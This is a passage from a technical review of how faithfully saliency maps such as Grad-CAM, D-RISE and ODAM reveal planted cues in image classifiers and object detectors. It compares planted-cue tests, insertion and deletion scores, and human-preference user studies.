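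| Normal classifier on tagged pictures, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Biased with normal classifier, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The normal classifier ignores the tag, yet its maps match the ideal almost as well as the biased classifier's do. On dogs, its gradient maps match even better. The first row, where guided backpropagation scores best, is therefore not good evidence on its own that the maps reveal the tag. Matching dark areas probably account for some of the similarity, but they raise the scores in both rows, so the comparison still counts against the maps.

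The last row simulates a user who has only untagged pictures. Low values mean that the biased classifier's maps look different from the normal one's. Some of that difference may come from retraining alone, and a user with only one classifier can't make the comparison. For the blurred background, all methods had trouble even when the tester knew about the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may help find unknown cues. A cue is hardest to find when it is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM could not reveal a planted patch when applied to a misclassified picture without the patch, and recommends tracing the error to training pictures instead. By contrast, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has an exercise in which every car picture has a white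 marker in the top-left corner. It prefers Grad-CAM to a plain gradient map for pictures without the marker, because the network still focuses on that corner. That may work for a marker in a fixed position, but a cue that moves with the object has no fixed location to inspect.

### Do the results carry over to natural evidence?

Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on pasted objects does not guarantee correct maps for real pictures, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their argument is reasonable for a method that keeps highlighting a dog the network ignores. It is less convincing when a method misses a cue because of the cue's position. A gradient map computed inside Faster R-CNN's proposed rectangle cannot highlight a marker well outside that rectangle, but it might still correctly rank the features inside.

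Success is harder to generalise because a coloured dot is small, has sharp edges and looks the same in every picture, so any method that favours high contrast will tend to highlight it. Natural context, such as the sea around a surfboard, covers a large area, varies between pictures and often lacks sharp edges. The blurred background resembles natural context more than the tag does, and it gave much worse results.

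Yamauchi and colleagues also examined errors by detectors without planted cues. One detector labelled a dog in front of a sky as a bird. VX-CODE highlighted the sky, while ODAM and SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted only the dog's body. The sky could plausibly have caused the error, since many bird pictures contain sky, but no independent check confirmed this.

On 200 misclassified detections from DETR, restoring patches in VX-CODE's order gave an insertion area of 0.707, compared with 0.627 for D-RISE, 0.463 for Grad-CAM and 0.413 for ODAM. VX-CODE had an advantage because it chooses patches by the same score that the test measures. ODAM's low result still suggests that restoring only the regions it marks does not readily reproduce the error. On deletion, however, ODAM (0.243) did slightly better than D-RISE (0.256) and Grad-CAM (0.286).

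A stronger planted-cue test for detectors would combine these designs. It would run a biased and a normal detector on the same marked picture, keep the target fixed, and include two hydrants, only one with a dot. The tester would first erase the dot to measure how much each detection depends on it. A faithful object-specific map should be bright on the dot only for detections that change when the dot is erased. Varying the share of marked training pictures would show whether the dot gets brighter on the map as the detector relies on it more.

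### Which map do people prefer?

Zhao and Chan used human judgement to support ODAM. They chose 120 correctly detected objects from COCO's 80 categories and showed 40 people four maps for each of 30 objects, which gave 1,200 responses. Participants ranked the maps by how reasonably each explained how the detector found the object. The table gives the percentage of responses for each rank.

| Map | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average rank |
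|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 53.8 | 35.4 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| D-RISE | 35.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.3 | 22.2 | 43.1 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.9 | 12.9 | 30.5 | 52.7 | 3.3 |

People clearly preferred ODAM, though its lead over D-RISE was smaller at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. When one of the two came first, it was ODAM 61% of the time, but D-RISE came last nine times as often as ODAM. This fits the speckled look of some D-RISE maps. The two Grad-CAM methods were weak competitors because their maps are not object-specific.

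The participants saw the picture, the detected object and the maps, but had no information about what the detector had used. They could judge whether a map looked like a sensible reason for the detection, which was in effect what they were asked, so their answers measure plausibility. Zhao and Chan describe the study as a test of user trust, but they are too generous in listing it among their evaluations of faithfulness. In their other user study, participants had to find the right person in a crowd. That task had correct answers, but they concerned which object the detector had found, not what it had used to find it.

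### Does the better detector have the better map?

In a second kind of study, people see the maps of a stronger and a weaker detector for an object that both found. The reasoning is that the stronger detector probably relies on better evidence, so a faithful method should give it a more sensible map.

| | D-RISE study | ODAM study |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-Tiny | Two versions of FCOS |
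| Mean average precision | 55.3% and 33.1% | 42.3% and 36.6% |
| Objects | 242 | 120 |
| Preferred the stronger detector's map | 50.2% | 38.2% |
| Preferred the weaker detector's map | 27.4% | 28.6% |

Petsiuk and colleagues collected five responses per object, on a five-point scale, from 32 online workers. The responses missing from the table presumably rated the two maps as similar. Excluding those, people chose the stronger detector's map 65% of the time with D-RISE and 57% with ODAM. The difference doesn't show that D-RISE better reveals detector quality, because the two detectors in its test differed by 22 points of precision and those in ODAM's test by only 6.

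Unlike the ranking study, this design has an external reference, because the researchers know which detector is more accurate. It shows that the maps contain some information about the detector, but its link to faithfulness is indirect. A weaker detector may lose an object under more of D-RISE's masks, which could make its map noisier even if both detectors relied on the same parts of the object. People would then prefer the cleaner map for a reason unrelated to which parts the detectors used. A detector can also be more accurate overall because it exploits a cue, such as a watermark, that appears in both the training and the test pictures, and its faithful maps would then look worse.

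### Why an outline is so persuasive

Because of confirmation bias, viewers tend to trust a map that fills the object's outline, and they may reject a faithful map that looks wrong. For the biased YOLOv3 detector, a faithful map of some detections would include a blue dot at the corner of the box. A viewer who doesn't know about the dots could easily mistake this one for a flaw and rank a map with a neat outline above the faithful one.

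In a 2020 study of classifiers with known bugs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each classifier and gave their reasons. For the normal classifier, 30% of those who saw gradient maps and 40% of those who saw SmoothGrad maps said they based their rating on the map highlighting what they had expected. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead participants to clearly reject it. Participants rejected the classifier trained on mislabelled images more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

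The ranking and better-detector studies for ODAM and D-RISE used only correct detections. This removed wrong labels, the cue people rely on most, and left participants with little to judge by except the map's appearance.

The 2022 study of unsuspected cues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of the two groups that the classifier might depend on spurious cues. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

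| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Biased classifier, not told | Biased classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat less willing to recommend the biased classifier, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. The only people who tended to reject it were those who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores, which measure a network's sensitivity to a named concept such as the tag. TCAV has an advantage here because someone must name the concept in advance, so the score draws users' attention to the suspected cue, whereas users of a heat map must notice it themselves.

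Both studies concern classifiers, but their design would also suit object-specific maps. Participants could see maps of one detection from a biased detector and a normal one, and predict which one will miss the object when someone erases the dot. Running both detectors on the altered picture would give the correct answer. Participants who just trusted the neater outline would often be wrong.
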